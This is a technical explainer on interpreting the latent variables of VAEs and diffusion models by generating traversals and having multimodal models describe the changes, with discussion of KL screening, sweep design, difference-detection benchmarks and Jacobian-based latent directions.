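# Explaining the latent variables of VAEs and diffusion models by perturbing them and having multimodal models describe the changes

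## Latent variables and the task of naming them

A generative model of images is a neural network that learns from a collection of pictures, such as faces, churches or handwritten digits, to produce new ones of the same kind. It computes each new picture from a set of internal numbers called latent variables. In a model of faces, one latent variable might control how light the hair is and another how wide the smile is, but the variables are only numbered, and nothing in the network records what each one controls.

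To find out what a latent variable controls, a person can change it step by step, keep the others fixed, and look at the resulting pictures. Since 2024, researchers have also used multimodal models, which are language models that accept images as well as text, to write a sentence describing what changes across the pictures. The two kinds of generator discussed here, variational autoencoders and diffusion models, use their latent variables quite differently.

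### Variational autoencoders

*Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) introduced the variational autoencoder (VAE), which treats every image as the result of two random draws. The first draw picks a vector of latent variables $z$ from a fixed distribution, the prior. The second picks an image $x$ from a distribution that depends on $z$. The usual prior is the standard Gaussian, under which the latent variables are independent and each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A network called the decoder turns $z$ into an image. A second network, the encoder, takes an image and outputs a mean $\mu_j$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_j$ for each latent variable $j$, which together describe the values that could have produced that image.

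Both networks train on one objective, the evidence lower bound (ELBO). The name comes from the fact that it never exceeds the log-probability that the model assigns to the image:

$$\log p(x) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\left[\log p(x|z)\right] \;-\; \mathrm{KL}\left(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\right)$$

Here $q(z|x)$ is the encoder's distribution, $p(x|z)$ the decoder's and $p(z)$ the prior. The first term is high when the decoder can rebuild the image from the encoder's output. The second subtracts a penalty, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the encoder's distribution lies from the prior. With Gaussians, the penalty splits into one charge per latent variable:

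$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - 1 - \log \sigma_j^2\right)$$

This penalty is zero only when the encoder returns mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If it does so for every image, the latent variable carries no information about any of them. Training therefore keeps a latent variable in use only where the gain in reconstruction offsets the penalty. If the model has more latent variables than it needs, some go unused. Kingma and Welling found that superfluous latent variables did not cause overfitting, which they attributed to the regularising effect of the bound.

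The Gaussian prior also puts all latent variables on the same scale, so a sweep from −3 to 3 covers about 99.7% of the values each takes when sampled from the prior.

### Diffusion models

A diffusion model generates an image by removing noise from it. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, define a forward process that adds a little Gaussian noise to a training image at each of 1,000 steps, until almost nothing of the image remains. The noisy image at step $t$ has a simple form:

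$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

where $x_0$ is the clean image, $\epsilon$ is the noise, and $\bar\alpha_t$ shrinks towards zero as $t$ grows. A network sees $x_t$ and $t$ and learns to predict $\epsilon$. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise and applies the network step by step in the opposite direction. The formulation has lasted: *Diffusion Models in Medical Image Inpainting* (2026), a review, still presents the basic model in these terms.

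The latent variables of this model are the noisy images $x_1$ to $x_T$, which Ho and colleagues note have the same dimensionality as the data. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels therefore has 196,608 latent values at every step. Each corresponds to one colour value of one pixel, so changing it alone would have no effect that anyone could describe. Explanations of diffusion models therefore usually focus on a latent direction, a vector in the model's latent or activation space along which one moves to change the image.

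Many current systems run the same process in a smaller space. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) first trains an autoencoder to compress images, then trains the diffusion model on the compressed versions. To generate a picture, the diffusion model produces a compressed version, and a single pass through the autoencoder's decoder turns it into a full-size image. Stable Diffusion, a widely used generator of this type, relies on the paper's method for steering the process with text. The compressed space keeps the two-dimensional layout of the picture, so its individual numbers are no easier to name than pixels of noise.

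### Traversals and disentanglement

A traversal is a series of images made by varying one latent variable or direction while holding the rest fixed. When Kingma and Welling introduced the VAE, they trained models with only two latent variables on handwritten digits and on photographs of one man's face, and printed the decoded images as a grid in which every row and column is a traversal.

A traversal is easy to read when only one thing changes along it. Researchers call latent variables disentangled when each controls only one factor of variation in the images. In *β-VAE*, Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017) tried to achieve this without labels. They multiplied the KL penalty in the formula above by an adjustable weight, β, which trades reconstruction accuracy against limited capacity and independence in the latent variables. A later variant, β-TCVAE, penalises the statistical dependence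 between latent variables directly.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how well unsupervised disentanglement works. For *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) trained more than 12,000 models, covering six methods and seven datasets, with 50 random seeds for each setting. The seed and the training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method. They also found no reliable way to identify the well-disentangled models without access to the true factors. A model's design is thus poor evidence that a given latent variable controls a single thing, so someone still has to look at the images to check.

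### Why a latent variable has no name

The ELBO contains images and probabilities but no words. It also does not depend on the order or sign of the latent variables. If the third is swapped with the fifth, or the sign of either is reversed, and the encoder and decoder are adjusted to match, the model fits the data exactly as well as before. A statement such as "the third latent variable is rotation" can therefore hold only for one trained network. Training again from another random seed may encode rotation in a different variable or spread it over several.

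Locatello and colleagues prove that, for any prior whose latent variables are independent, every perfectly disentangled model has infinitely many counterparts that produce the same distribution of images but in which every latent variable affects every factor. Images alone are therefore not enough to tell these models apart. For example, suppose a generator has two independent standard Gaussian latent variables, one for the size of a shape and one for its horizontal position. Their sum and difference, each divided by $\sqrt{2}$, are also independent standard Gaussians. A decoder that takes these new variables and first recovers the old ones produces the same images with the same frequencies, but traversing either new variable changes both the shape's size and its position.

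An inductive bias is an assumption that makes a learning method prefer some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. Rombach and colleagues, for instance, use the phrase for the way their network's architecture suits data with a spatial layout. In work on naming latent variables, it has a narrower meaning, an assumption built into a generative model about how its latent variables relate to each other or to given properties. Locatello and colleagues conclude that disentanglement needs such assumptions about both the model and the data. This does not rule out disentanglement in practice, since real data may have structure that a well-chosen bias can exploit.

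Even perfectly disentangled latent variables would still need names. *Where and What?*, a paper on interpretable representations, defines interpretability as a match between what the model learned and concepts that people have defined, and says that achieving this without labels sounds impossible. A multimodal model offers a way around this because it has learned a human vocabulary from its own training. It can apply that vocabulary to a finished generator without changing the generator.

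Some latent variables have nothing to name. *disentangled vae*, a personal replication of β-VAE on GitHub, is a typical example. It trained a model with ten latent variables on simple white shapes, moved each variable from −3 to 3, and recorded what changed. Five variables received labels: "Pos X", "Pos Y", "Rotation", "Rotation?" and "Scale?". The other five have no label, and their listed variances (apparently the encoder's) are between 0.89 and 0.95, close to the prior's variance of 1. The labelled variables have variances of 0.004 or less. With the mean at zero, the KL divergence from the prior is under 0.002 for a latent variable with variance 0.92, and about 3.8 for "Pos X", which has variance 0.0002. The unlabelled variables have such low KL divergence because they encode almost nothing, so an accurate description of their traversals would report no pattern.

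A latent variable that is not idle may still have an empty label, either because it mixes several factors that no short phrase covers or because its effect is too faint or too irregular for anyone to see. The question marks in that list also show that a person can look at the right images and still be unsure of the label.

### The task

The task has two inputs, a trained generator and one of its latent variables or directions. The output is a plain-language sentence that describes what the variable or direction controls, or a statement that there is no clear explanation. *LatentExplainer* (Zhu, Choi and colleagues, 2024) adds a third input, one or more formulas that express the inductive bias the generator satisfies.

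The sentence is a claim about the whole generator. "The hair becomes lighter" should hold for faces the generator has yet to produce as well as for the row of faces on display. Researchers in explainable AI call this a global explanation. A local explanation concerns a single output, such as why a classifier took a particular photograph for a dog. The sentence also differs from a caption, which lists what is in a picture, because it should leave out the content that stays the same along the traversal.

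Naming a latent variable is also the reverse of image editing. An editor knows the change they want, such as a smile, and looks for a direction that produces it, while naming starts with a direction and looks for words to describe its effect. *LatentExplainer* observes that traversals have mostly been used for visualisation and editing, with names taken from predefined attributes or added by hand. Names are harder to check than edits, because an edit is good if the picture looks right, but a name can be wrong even when every picture in the traversal is flawless.

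### The test images

Six image datasets recur in this work. Two are synthetic. A program generated every image in them from known settings, so the true factors are available for comparison.

| Dataset | Images | True factors |
|---|---|---|
| dSprites | White 2D shapes on black | Shape (3 values), scale (6), rotation (40), horizontal and vertical position (32 each) |
| 3DShapes | A solid object in a coloured room | Floor, wall and object colour (10 each), scale (8), shape (4), orientation (15) |
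| MNIST | Handwritten digits, 0 to 9, in greyscale | Only the digit |
| CelebA-HQ | 30,000 celebrity faces | Not known |
| AFHQ | Faces of cats, dogs and wild animals | Not known |
| LSUN-Church | Photographs of church buildings | Not known |

Multiplying the number of values for each factor gives 737,280 pictures for dSprites and 480,000 for 3DShapes, matching the sizes *LatentExplainer* reports. The photographs have no such list of factors, so a description can only be compared with what people see. Some of this difficulty remains with the synthetic sets, because a generator trained on dSprites may have learned a latent variable that mixes size and position. The correct description of that variable would then match no single entry in the table.

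### From naming by eye to naming by model

For about a decade after the first VAE, people named traversals by looking at them, as in the GitHub replication. This works for ten latent variables but is slow for thousands of directions.

In February 2024, Zhu, Liu and colleagues, a group mostly at Emory University, posted the workshop paper *Explaining Latent Representations of Generative Models with Large Multimodal Models*, in which GPT-4-vision, OpenAI's multimodal model at the time, described traversals of VAEs. They say that, to their knowledge, they were the first to use a multimodal model for this purpose. They also state that not all latent variables have semantic meaning, and their method withholds a description when repeated answers disagree.

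*LatentExplainer*, from an overlapping team, followed in June 2024 and appeared at CIKM, a conference on information and knowledge management, in November 2025. It extends the method to diffusion models and tells the multimodal model which assumptions the generator satisfies: that latent variables are independent, fall into groups, or depend on a given property. Its experiments use GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so its scores reflect the visual abilities of models from 2024.

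With a checking stage added, the full procedure runs as follows:

1. Take a trained generator and choose one latent variable or latent direction to explain.
2. Write down the inductive bias that the generator satisfies, if there is one, and turn it into a sentence for the prompt.
3. Pick a starting point in the latent space, then move the chosen variable or direction through a series of values and hold the rest fixed.
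4. Decode each point into an image and arrange the images in order. Where the inductive bias calls for a comparison, make further rows from other starting points.
5. Give the images and the prompt to a multimodal model. Ask for the pattern of change in one sentence, and allow the answer "No clear explanation".
6. Repeat the request several times and compute the certainty score, the average pairwise similarity of the answers.
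7. If the score reaches a threshold set in advance, keep the answer that is most similar to the others. Otherwise report that there is no clear explanation.
8. Check the result, either against reference descriptions written by human annotators or against new images from the generator itself.

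## Perturbing a VAE latent variable and having the images described

A VAE is the easiest generator to explain this way, because each latent variable is a single number on a known scale. Take a VAE with six latent variables trained on 3DShapes, and suppose the third variable needs a name. Draw six numbers from the standard Gaussian. These form the base code, and the decoder turns them into an ordinary picture, perhaps a blue cylinder in a room with a red floor. Now replace the third number with −3 and decode, then with a slightly larger value, and continue up to 3. Picture $k$ in the traversal of variable $i$ is

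$$x^{(k)} = G(z_1,\dots,z_{i-1},\,v_k,\,z_{i+1},\dots,z_M)$$

where $G$ is the decoder, $M$ is the number of latent variables and $v_k$ is the $k$-th value in the sweep. The sweep overwrites the base code's own value for variable $i$. The other five values stay as drawn and set the scene in which the change takes place.

The multimodal model then receives the pictures side by side, ordered from the lowest value to the highest, with a short instruction. In *LatentExplainer*, Zhu and colleagues end every prompt with "What is the pattern of change? Write in a sentence." and an instruction to write "No clear explanation" if the model finds no clear pattern. A useful answer states what changes and in which direction, for example "the object grows from left to right".

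### Choosing the step size

In their 2024 workshop study, Zhu and colleagues moved each variable from −3 to 3 in steps of 0.6, which gives 11 images. *LatentExplainer* covers the same range in steps of 1.5, which gives five.

The range extends three standard deviations to either side of the mean, but most values sampled from the prior lie near the middle. About 87% fall between −1.5 and 1.5, and fewer than 5% lie beyond ±2. At ±3, the probability density is about 1% of its value at 0. An evenly spaced sweep therefore overrepresents rare values, since four of the 11 images, or two of the five, come from values beyond ±2.

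These extreme images make the change easy to see, but they can also exaggerate it. In one dSprites example from *LatentExplainer*, GPT-4o describes a white shape that shrinks "until it disappears". Every image in dSprites contains a shape, so the empty picture comes from a part of the latent space where the decoder's output no longer resembles its training data. "The shape gets smaller" would better describe what the variable does in typical images.

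A coarse sweep can also miss a change. Suppose a variable turns a white square through a full circle between −3 and 3. With a step of 1.5, the square turns 90 degrees between images, and all five look identical because a square looks the same after a quarter turn. With a step of 0.6, the square turns 36 degrees at a time and the rotation is obvious. Turns this large seem to occur, since another of GPT-4o's published descriptions is of a white shape rotating 90 degrees between consecutive images.

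The drawback of a fine sweep is that neighbouring images differ less. For one part of *VLM-SubtleBench*, a set of image-comparison questions, Kim, Lee and Park (2026) drew simple shapes, changed one of them by a controlled amount and asked GPT-4o what was different. GPT-4o needed a brightness change of roughly 25% to get more than 70% of the answers right, and at 5% it did about as well as guessing. If a latent variable brightens an object by 50% over its whole range, neighbouring images differ by 5% in a row of 11 and by 12.5% in a row of five. The first and last images differ by the full 50% in both rows, so it may help to ask the model to compare those two. *Just Noticeable Difference for Large Multimodal Models* (2025) studies such thresholds directly, in 20 models and in people.

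The two papers by Zhu and colleagues also differ in their prompts and multimodal models, so their results do not show which step size is better. A reasonable compromise is to generate 11 images, check by eye or by pixel differences that five coarsely spaced ones miss no changes, and then send only those five to the multimodal model.

The layout of the images may matter too. The prompts in *LatentExplainer* refer to "rows of images", which suggests that the model receives a single composite picture. Kim and colleagues found that joining two images into one lowered the accuracy of GPT-5-main, the version of GPT-5 without extended reasoning, on nine of their ten types of difference. Its average accuracy fell from 71.3% to 68.2%, and its accuracy on spatial changes from 50.1% to 44.6%. They tested pairs rather than longer rows, but sending the images as separate, numbered files is an easy precaution.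 Image size may also matter. *Disentanglement in Difference* (2025) notes that dSprites and 3DShapes images measure only 64 by 64 pixels. A row of five is therefore 320 pixels wide and 64 high.

### Leaving out inactive variables

Some latent variables do nothing, and the encoder can identify them before any image goes to the multimodal model. The tool is the ELBO's KL charge for variable $j$ and image $x$:

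$$D_j(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - \ln \sigma_j^2 - 1\right)$$

We can screen a model by running a few thousand images through the encoder, computing $D_j$ for each image, and averaging over the images. This gives one number per latent variable.

- If the encoder returns $\mu_j = 0$ and $\sigma_j = 1$, then $D_j = \tfrac{1}{2}(0 + 1 - 0 - 1) = 0$. This is the score of an inactive variable.
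- If it returns $\mu_j = 1$ and $\sigma_j = 0.1$, then $\sigma_j^2 = 0.01$ and $\ln \sigma_j^2 \approx -4.605$, so $D_j \approx \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + 0.01 + 4.605 - 1) \approx 2.31$ nats. A nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms, and 2.31 nats are about 3.3 bits.

In the second case, the mean contributes only 0.5 nats and the small standard deviation contributes the other 1.81. An image with a mean of 0 would therefore still score 1.81 nats, so an active variable cannot look inactive just because its means average out to zero.

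When the average is near zero, the traversal shows the same picture five or 11 times. During training, the decoder receives a random number in the variable's position, unrelated to the image it must rebuild. Responding to that number would make the reconstruction worse, so the decoder learns to ignore it.

No single cut-off score works for every model. In the GitHub replication described earlier, the gap between labelled and unlabelled variables was so wide that almost any threshold would have worked. A large β in a β-VAE lowers all the scores, so looking for a gap within each model is safer than using the same threshold across models. Borderline variables can be kept. A high score shows that a variable is active, but the variable may still have no clear name.

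In both papers, Zhu and colleagues also send inactive variables to the multimodal model and identify them by disagreement between its repeated answers. This works if the model reports no change, or if it reports a different nonexistent change each time. Models differ widely in how often they report nonexistent changes. In *DiffSpot*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed 13 multimodal models 500 pairs of identical web page screenshots and asked for the differences. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 reported a difference in 0.4% of the pairs, Kimi K2.5 in 12.8% and the small GLM-4.6V-Flash in 24.2%. A model that kept reporting the same nonexistent change would also get a high certainty score, so it is better not to show it an inactive variable's row.

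### Using several base codes

A single traversal shows a variable's effect for one base code, and the effect may differ for others. This can happen even when the latent variables are independent, because the decoder can still combine values that the prior draws independently. Suppose a decoder shifts a shape sideways by an amount proportional to $z_1 z_2$. Raising $z_1$ moves the shape to the right if the base code has $z_2 = 2$, but to the left if it has $z_2 = -2$. The shape hardly moves if $z_2$ is close to zero, and about 8% of base codes have $z_2$ within ±0.1.

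With only one base code, the describer also cannot separate the change from the other features of the object. One of GPT-4o's published descriptions in *LatentExplainer* attributes the pattern to "the blue cylindrical object changing its scale slightly". Blue and cylindrical are probably features of the base code, since a size variable should work just as well on a red sphere. Adding rows with objects of other shapes and colours would make it easier to leave those words out. A different base code can also help with the rotating square. Squares repeat after 90 degrees and ellipses after 180, but the hearts in dSprites repeat only after a full turn, so a base code that decodes to a heart shows a rotation that a square might hide.

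Researchers who inspect traversals by eye already start from encoded images. *Zero-Shot Visual Generalization in Robot Manipulation* (2025) encodes a batch of camera images from a real robot arm and traverses the same latent dimension from several of them. One dimension moves a cube along the x-axis. Another advantage of starting from encoded images instead of random draws is that the other variables keep a combination of values that belongs to a real picture.

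If a description is wrong for a fraction $p$ of base codes, the probability that $n$ random base codes all fail to reveal the error is $(1-p)^n$. For $p = 0.2$, this probability is 80% with one base code, 33% with five and 11% with ten. Generating ten rows of five images still takes little compute, and only a few of the rows need to go into the final prompt.

The workshop study describes drawing a base code and varying one variable at a time, but not repeating the traversal from other base codes. For generators with independent latent variables, *LatentExplainer* adds a second row of images, made after shifting another variable, and asks the multimodal model for the pattern that both rows share. If rows from different base codes have nothing in common, the correct output is either a conditional description ("with $z_2$ high, the shape moves right") or no description.

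### The 2024 experiment

For the workshop study, Zhu and colleagues trained a standard VAE, a β-VAE and a β-TCVAE on each of three datasets (MNIST, dSprites and 3DShapes). Each of the nine models had six latent variables. With one traversal of 11 images per variable, this gives 54 traversals and 594 images.

Six latent variables are exactly enough for the six factors of 3DShapes. The paper also lists six factors for dSprites, but one of them, colour, is always white, so a perfectly disentangled dSprites model would have one variable left over.

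The authors gave the same images and prompt to four multimodal models: GPT-4-vision, Google's chatbot Bard, and the openly available LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP. They set the sampling temperature to 1 for every model except Bard, so repeated requests could produce different sentences. Two annotators each wrote two reference descriptions of every traversal, for a total of four per traversal.

In early 2024, GPT-4-vision was the only one of the four models that could do the task reasonably well. It did best overall, both in the authors' reading of the answers and, with exceptions, in text-overlap scores against the reference descriptions. Only GPT-4-vision recognised the MNIST digits accurately and explained how they changed. Bard answered the question, but the variables and patterns it named were not always accurate. LLaVA-1.5 described the images without naming what varied, and InstructBLIP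 often repeated the instructions. These last two failures have more to do with following a prompt than with recognising images.

In the paper's example of a VAE trained on 3DShapes, two of the six latent variables received "No clear explanation". For another, GPT-4-vision misidentified a change in the wall's orientation as a change in background colour. The dataset has six factors and the model has six variables, so the two variables without a clear pattern suggest that this VAE failed to give each factor its own variable.

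### Errors in reading the images

The wall example is typical. Zhu and colleagues write that GPT-4-vision tended to mistake other latent variables for colour and was not sensitive to scale, position or orientation. Its descriptions of colour changes were also sometimes inaccurate. These weaknesses matter for the chosen datasets because scale, rotation and the two positions are four of the five factors that vary in dSprites, and scale and orientation are two of the six in 3DShapes.

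GPT-4-vision made a different error when a variable controlled several factors at once, typically naming only one of them. In the earlier example of a variable that changes both the size and position of a shape, "The shape grows" would be true of every image in the row, but a reader would wrongly think that the variable was disentangled. This makes an incomplete description harder to catch than a false one. The certainty score helps somewhat, since answers varied more for entangled variables in the experiments, but it helps little if the model names the same factor every time.

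The authors present these as observations and do not break the errors down by factor, so it is unclear whether GPT-4-vision missed, say, a third of the rotations or nearly all of them.

The later *LatentExplainer* used GPT-4o to describe the images and reports a somewhat different list of weaknesses. It finds that GPT-4o has better vision on most tasks but is still "incapable of identifying intricate facial features, positions, and orientations". Colour and scale are no longer on the list, and the published examples include plausible descriptions of both. In one traversal of a β-TCVAE trained on faces, GPT-4o also names two changes together, a lighter complexion and lighter hair. Zhu and colleagues chose these examples, which therefore show what GPT-4o could do at its best but not how often it did so.

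### Newer multimodal models

Benchmarks from 2026 measure how well multimodal models find the difference between two similar images. None of those discussed here uses traversals, but several cover the kinds of change that traversals produce. The benchmarks also test much stronger models than GPT-4o, the newest from mid-2026.

The results depend a great deal on how the question is asked. For *VDiff-Bench*, Wan, Zheng and Chang (2026) wrote 1,756 multiple-choice questions, each with one true difference, two false ones and the option "no difference". Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 89.6% correctly and Kimi K2.5 89.2%. For *DiffSpot*, Zhang and colleagues changed one visual property of one element on a web page and asked the models to list the differences in free text. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 40.7% of the changes and Kimi K2.5 36.4%. The two benchmarks use different images, so the format cannot account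 for the whole gap. But Kim and colleagues found a similar contrast within one benchmark. GPT-5-thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5, averages 77.8% on their multiple-choice questions, while a language model judge accepts only 43.0% of its free-text descriptions.

Describing the differences between two images in free text is called image difference captioning, and *DiffCap-Bench* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is another benchmark for it. Describing a traversal is also a free-text task, so the free-text scores are the better guide, although they probably understate performance on a strong traversal. Benchmark designers deliberately keep the differences small, while a sweep from −3 to 3 makes them as large as the generator allows and shows them over several images.

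The table lists the weaknesses from the two papers by Zhu and colleagues alongside the closest multiple-choice results. For Wan and colleagues, 33.3% is the average score of someone who knows that "no difference" is never correct and guesses among the other three options.

| Type of change | Closest test | Best score | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of an object or region | Wan and colleagues, regional colour | 95.9% (Kimi K2.5) | 33.3% by guessing |
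| Scale | Wan and colleagues, object replacement, count or size | 97.5% (Kimi K2.5 and Doubao Seed 1.6 Vision) | 33.3% by guessing |
| Position | Wan and colleagues, position | 88.6% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 57.6% without seeing the images |
| Position and rotation of an object | Kim and colleagues, spatial | 59.9% (GPT-5-thinking) | People 95.0%, GPT-4o 42.4%, guessing 36.6% |
| Camera movement, including rotation | Kim and colleagues, viewpoint | 68.5% (GPT-5-thinking) | People 98.0%, GPT-4o 51.4%, guessing 42.1% |
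| Facial expression | Kim and colleagues, emotion | 93.1% (GPT-5-thinking) | People 93.0%, GPT-4o 89.5%, guessing 50.0% |

Models have improved most at recognising colour changes. Besides changing single regions, Wan and colleagues shifted the colour of whole face photographs by at most 12 of the 255 levels in each channel (under 5%). Kimi K2.5 identified 93.9% of these shifts, whereas GPT-4o performed close to chance when the brightness of one shape changed by 5%. It is unknown whether newer models still name colour when something else is changing. Wan and colleagues report how often each model picks a false description, but not how often that description concerns colour.

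Results for scale also look good, but the category includes replaced objects and changed counts, which are easier to notice than a modest change in size. In controlled tests by Kim and colleagues, GPT-4o recognised size changes reliably only when a large object changed a lot.

Multimodal models are still weak on position and orientation. The 88.6% for position in the table is less impressive than it looks, because a program that saw only the capitalisation and punctuation of the answer options reached 57.6%. On Kim and colleagues' spatial questions, which ask how an object has moved or turned between two video frames, the best model trails people by 35 percentage points. Neither benchmark has a separate category for orientation, so the size of that weakness is hard to judge. *MinCU* (Mu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that most models, including the strongest closed ones, struggle to both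 describe a single small change and mark where it occurred.

The score on the emotion questions is encouraging for variables that control a smile, but it has little bearing on the intricate features that GPT-4o missed. The emotion questions specify what to look for, which is the stronger expression in a pair of images, while the open question "What is the pattern of change?" does not. They also don't cover changes in the shape of the nose or the set of the eyes.

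None of these tests checks whether a model names only one factor when several change. *DiffSpot* and *MinCU* change one thing per pair. *VDiff-Bench* includes puzzle pictures with many differences, but each question asks for a single true one. A model could score 100% on all three and still describe only some of the changes that an entangled variable causes. For now, the practical safeguard is to ask explicitly for every property that changes, and to ask again about properties that the first answer left out.

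A model's ability to detect particular kinds of change matters as much as its general strength. Grok 4.3 scored 89.4% on regional colour but only 15.3% on texture and 5.3% on image noise, where it mostly answered that there was no difference. The three small open models in *VDiff-Bench*, with seven to eight billion parameters, chose "no difference" on 51% to 81% of the questions about faint changes such as overall colour and lighting. If the prompt allows "No clear explanation", such a model could dismiss a latent variable that has a regular effect. Because dSprites and 3DShapes record the true factors, a researcher can test the model beforehand on a row of original images in which only the rotation changes, with no generator involved.

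Changing the input can also help a little. Kim and colleagues raised GPT-5-main's average from 71.3% to 73.1% by having it reason before answering. They also tried adding a subtraction image, which shows the absolute difference between the two originals at each pixel in greyscale. This left the average unchanged but raised accuracy on spatial changes from 50.1% to 55.4%, and they note that it helps when objects move but the viewpoint is fixed. Many dSprites traversals show this kind of movement, so a subtraction image of the first and last pictures seems worth trying for position and rotation. It should come after the KL screen, because the method rescales the largest difference to full brightness, which would turn an inactive variable's invisible decoder noise into a striking pattern.

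## Finding and perturbing directions in a diffusion model

We can explain a VAE with six latent variables by naming each one. This doesn't work for a diffusion model, because its latent variables are the values of noisy images, and none of them has a describable effect on its own. Changing all of them at once along a random direction doesn't help either. Park, Kwon and colleagues (2023) tried this on a model of faces and on Stable Diffusion in *Understanding the Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, and the pictures became distorted without any nameable change.

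The dimension of the space explains much of this. According to *Be Tangential to Manifold* (2025), a VAE's latent space parameterises the set of realistic images, so a moderate step in any direction tends to produce another realistic image. The noise space of a diffusion model is high-dimensional, and most of its directions don't correspond to anything a person would recognise.

Before generating a traversal, a researcher therefore has to choose a part of the model to perturb and search it for directions that change the picture in a regular way. Four options are in use:

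- the noisy image at a chosen step
- the activations in the middle of the denoising network, known as h-space
- the network's weights, through small trained add-ons called adapters
- features that a second network, a sparse autoencoder, finds in the activations

The choice often affects where a direction's name comes from. A multimodal model can describe the perturbed images, as with a VAE, but some methods take the name from a prompt or from unperturbed images, and others convert activations directly into text.

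### H-space

Ho and colleagues' model (DDPM) and Stable Diffusion both denoise with a U-Net, a network that shrinks its input to a coarse grid and then expands it again. H-space is the space of activations at the bottleneck, where the grid is coarsest. Kwon and colleagues proposed it as a semantic latent space in 2022 and observed that it is locally linear, which in practice means that adding the same vector to the activations of different images tends to cause the same kind of change. *SCALEX* (Zeng, Chen and Wong, 2025) cites their work as evidence that such vectors keep their effect from one denoising step to another.

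Despite its name, the bottleneck can hold more values than the network's input. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, it has 1,280 channels on an 8 by 8 grid, or 81,920 values, while the compressed image that enters the network has only 16,384. The bottleneck of the larger SDXL has about 1.3 million. H-space is useful because it behaves regularly, but finding directions in it still requires a method.

### Directions from the Jacobian

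Park and colleagues perturb the noisy image and use h-space to decide which perturbations matter. Their assumption is that a change to the noisy image is meaningful if the bottleneck responds strongly to it. The search has four steps:

1. Take a noisy image $x$ at timestep $t$ and run the U-Net as far as the bottleneck. This gives the activations $h = f(x)$.
2. Form the Jacobian $J$, the matrix of derivatives of every bottleneck value with respect to every value in $x$. A small shift $v$ in the noisy image then moves the bottleneck by $u = Jv$.
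3. Measure the size of $v$ by the movement it causes, $\|v\|_{\mathrm{pb}}^2 = v^\top J^\top J v$. In geometry this is a pullback metric, because it carries the notion of distance in h-space back to the noisy image.
4. Find the unit vector $v_1$ with the largest size in this sense, then the largest one perpendicular to $v_1$, and so on.

The resulting vectors $v_i$ are the right singular vectors of $J$. They satisfy $Jv_i = \Lambda_i u_i$, where the singular value $\Lambda_i$ is how far the bottleneck moves per unit step along $v_i$, and $u_i$ is the direction it moves in h-space.

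A model with two pixels and two bottleneck values shows what this does. Suppose

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

Raising the first pixel by 1 moves the bottleneck by $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$. A change of the same length moves it by 3 if it raises both pixels equally, but by only 1 if it raises one and lowers the other by the same amount. The first latent direction is therefore the one that raises both pixels equally, and changing one pixel at a time would not reveal it.

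The full matrix is too large to compute, since for Stable Diffusion 1.5 it would have more than 1.3 billion entries for a single image at a single timestep. Park and colleagues approximate the leading vectors with the power method, which repeatedly multiplies a set of random vectors by $J$ and its transpose until they converge. Finding 50 directions takes three to four minutes on one RTX 3090 graphics card, and finding three takes about ten seconds.

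The singular values work roughly like the KL screen for VAEs, because the bottleneck hardly responds to a direction with a small $\Lambda_i$. But they measure the response inside the network, so a direction with a high value may not visibly change the picture.

The ranking also doesn't measure how meaningful each direction is. When Park and colleagues projected random vectors onto the space spanned by the directions they had found, the pictures changed in sensible ways, for example in pose. This suggests that the method finds a useful subspace, but that the individual axes within it are less special. If two singular values are equal, any rotation of the two vectors satisfies the definition equally well. A similar problem arises with the VAE whose variables encode the sum and difference of size and position.

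To see what a direction does, Park and colleagues start from a real photograph and run DDIM, a sampler that adds no fresh noise, in reverse to recover the noise that would generate it. They denoise to timestep $t$, shift the noisy image once, and finish denoising. Adding $\gamma v$ directly sometimes produced noisy pictures, so they use a different update:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \gamma\left[\epsilon_\theta(x+v) - \epsilon_\theta(x)\right]$$

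Here $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's noise prediction and $\gamma$ sets the strength. The network runs on both the shifted image and the original, and the difference between its two predictions replaces $v$. They found that this gives similar edits with fewer artefacts, especially in Stable Diffusion, but say they do not yet understand why. The difference may keep the parts of $v$ to which the network responds and drop the rest.

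The edits changed attributes such as age, gender, species and texture, which the authors named themselves by looking at the pictures. They also report that some directions were entangled. Adding a beard turned a woman into a man, so "adds a beard" would be an incomplete name for that direction. They attribute this to the rarity of bearded women in the training data.

### The formula in *LatentExplainer*

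In *LatentExplainer*, Zhu and colleagues hand the naming to a multimodal model. They take the update from Park and colleagues but write it as

$$\tilde{z} = z + \gamma\left[G(z+z_i) - G(z)\right]$$

where $z_i$ is the latent direction. They call $G$ a "diffusion decoder" and write the resulting images as $G(\tilde{z})$. The notation is confusing because $G$ stands for two different operations. In the original equation, the brackets hold the noise-predicting network. The confusion may come from Park and colleagues, whose text at one point describes the same step as passing the vector through "the decoder".

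Anyone who reimplements the method needs to keep the two apart. In Stable Diffusion, a decoder that returned finished pictures would output 786,432 values for a 512 by 512 colour image, which cannot fit into a sum with the 16,384 values of $z$. In DDPM the sizes match, so the mistaken version would run without an error message and mix the difference between two finished pictures into the noise. A clearer version is

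$$\tilde{z} = z + \gamma\left[\epsilon_\theta(z+z_i,t) - \epsilon_\theta(z,t)\right], \qquad \text{image} = D_t(\tilde{z})$$

where $D_t$ stands for all the remaining denoising steps, followed in Stable Diffusion by the autoencoder's decoder.

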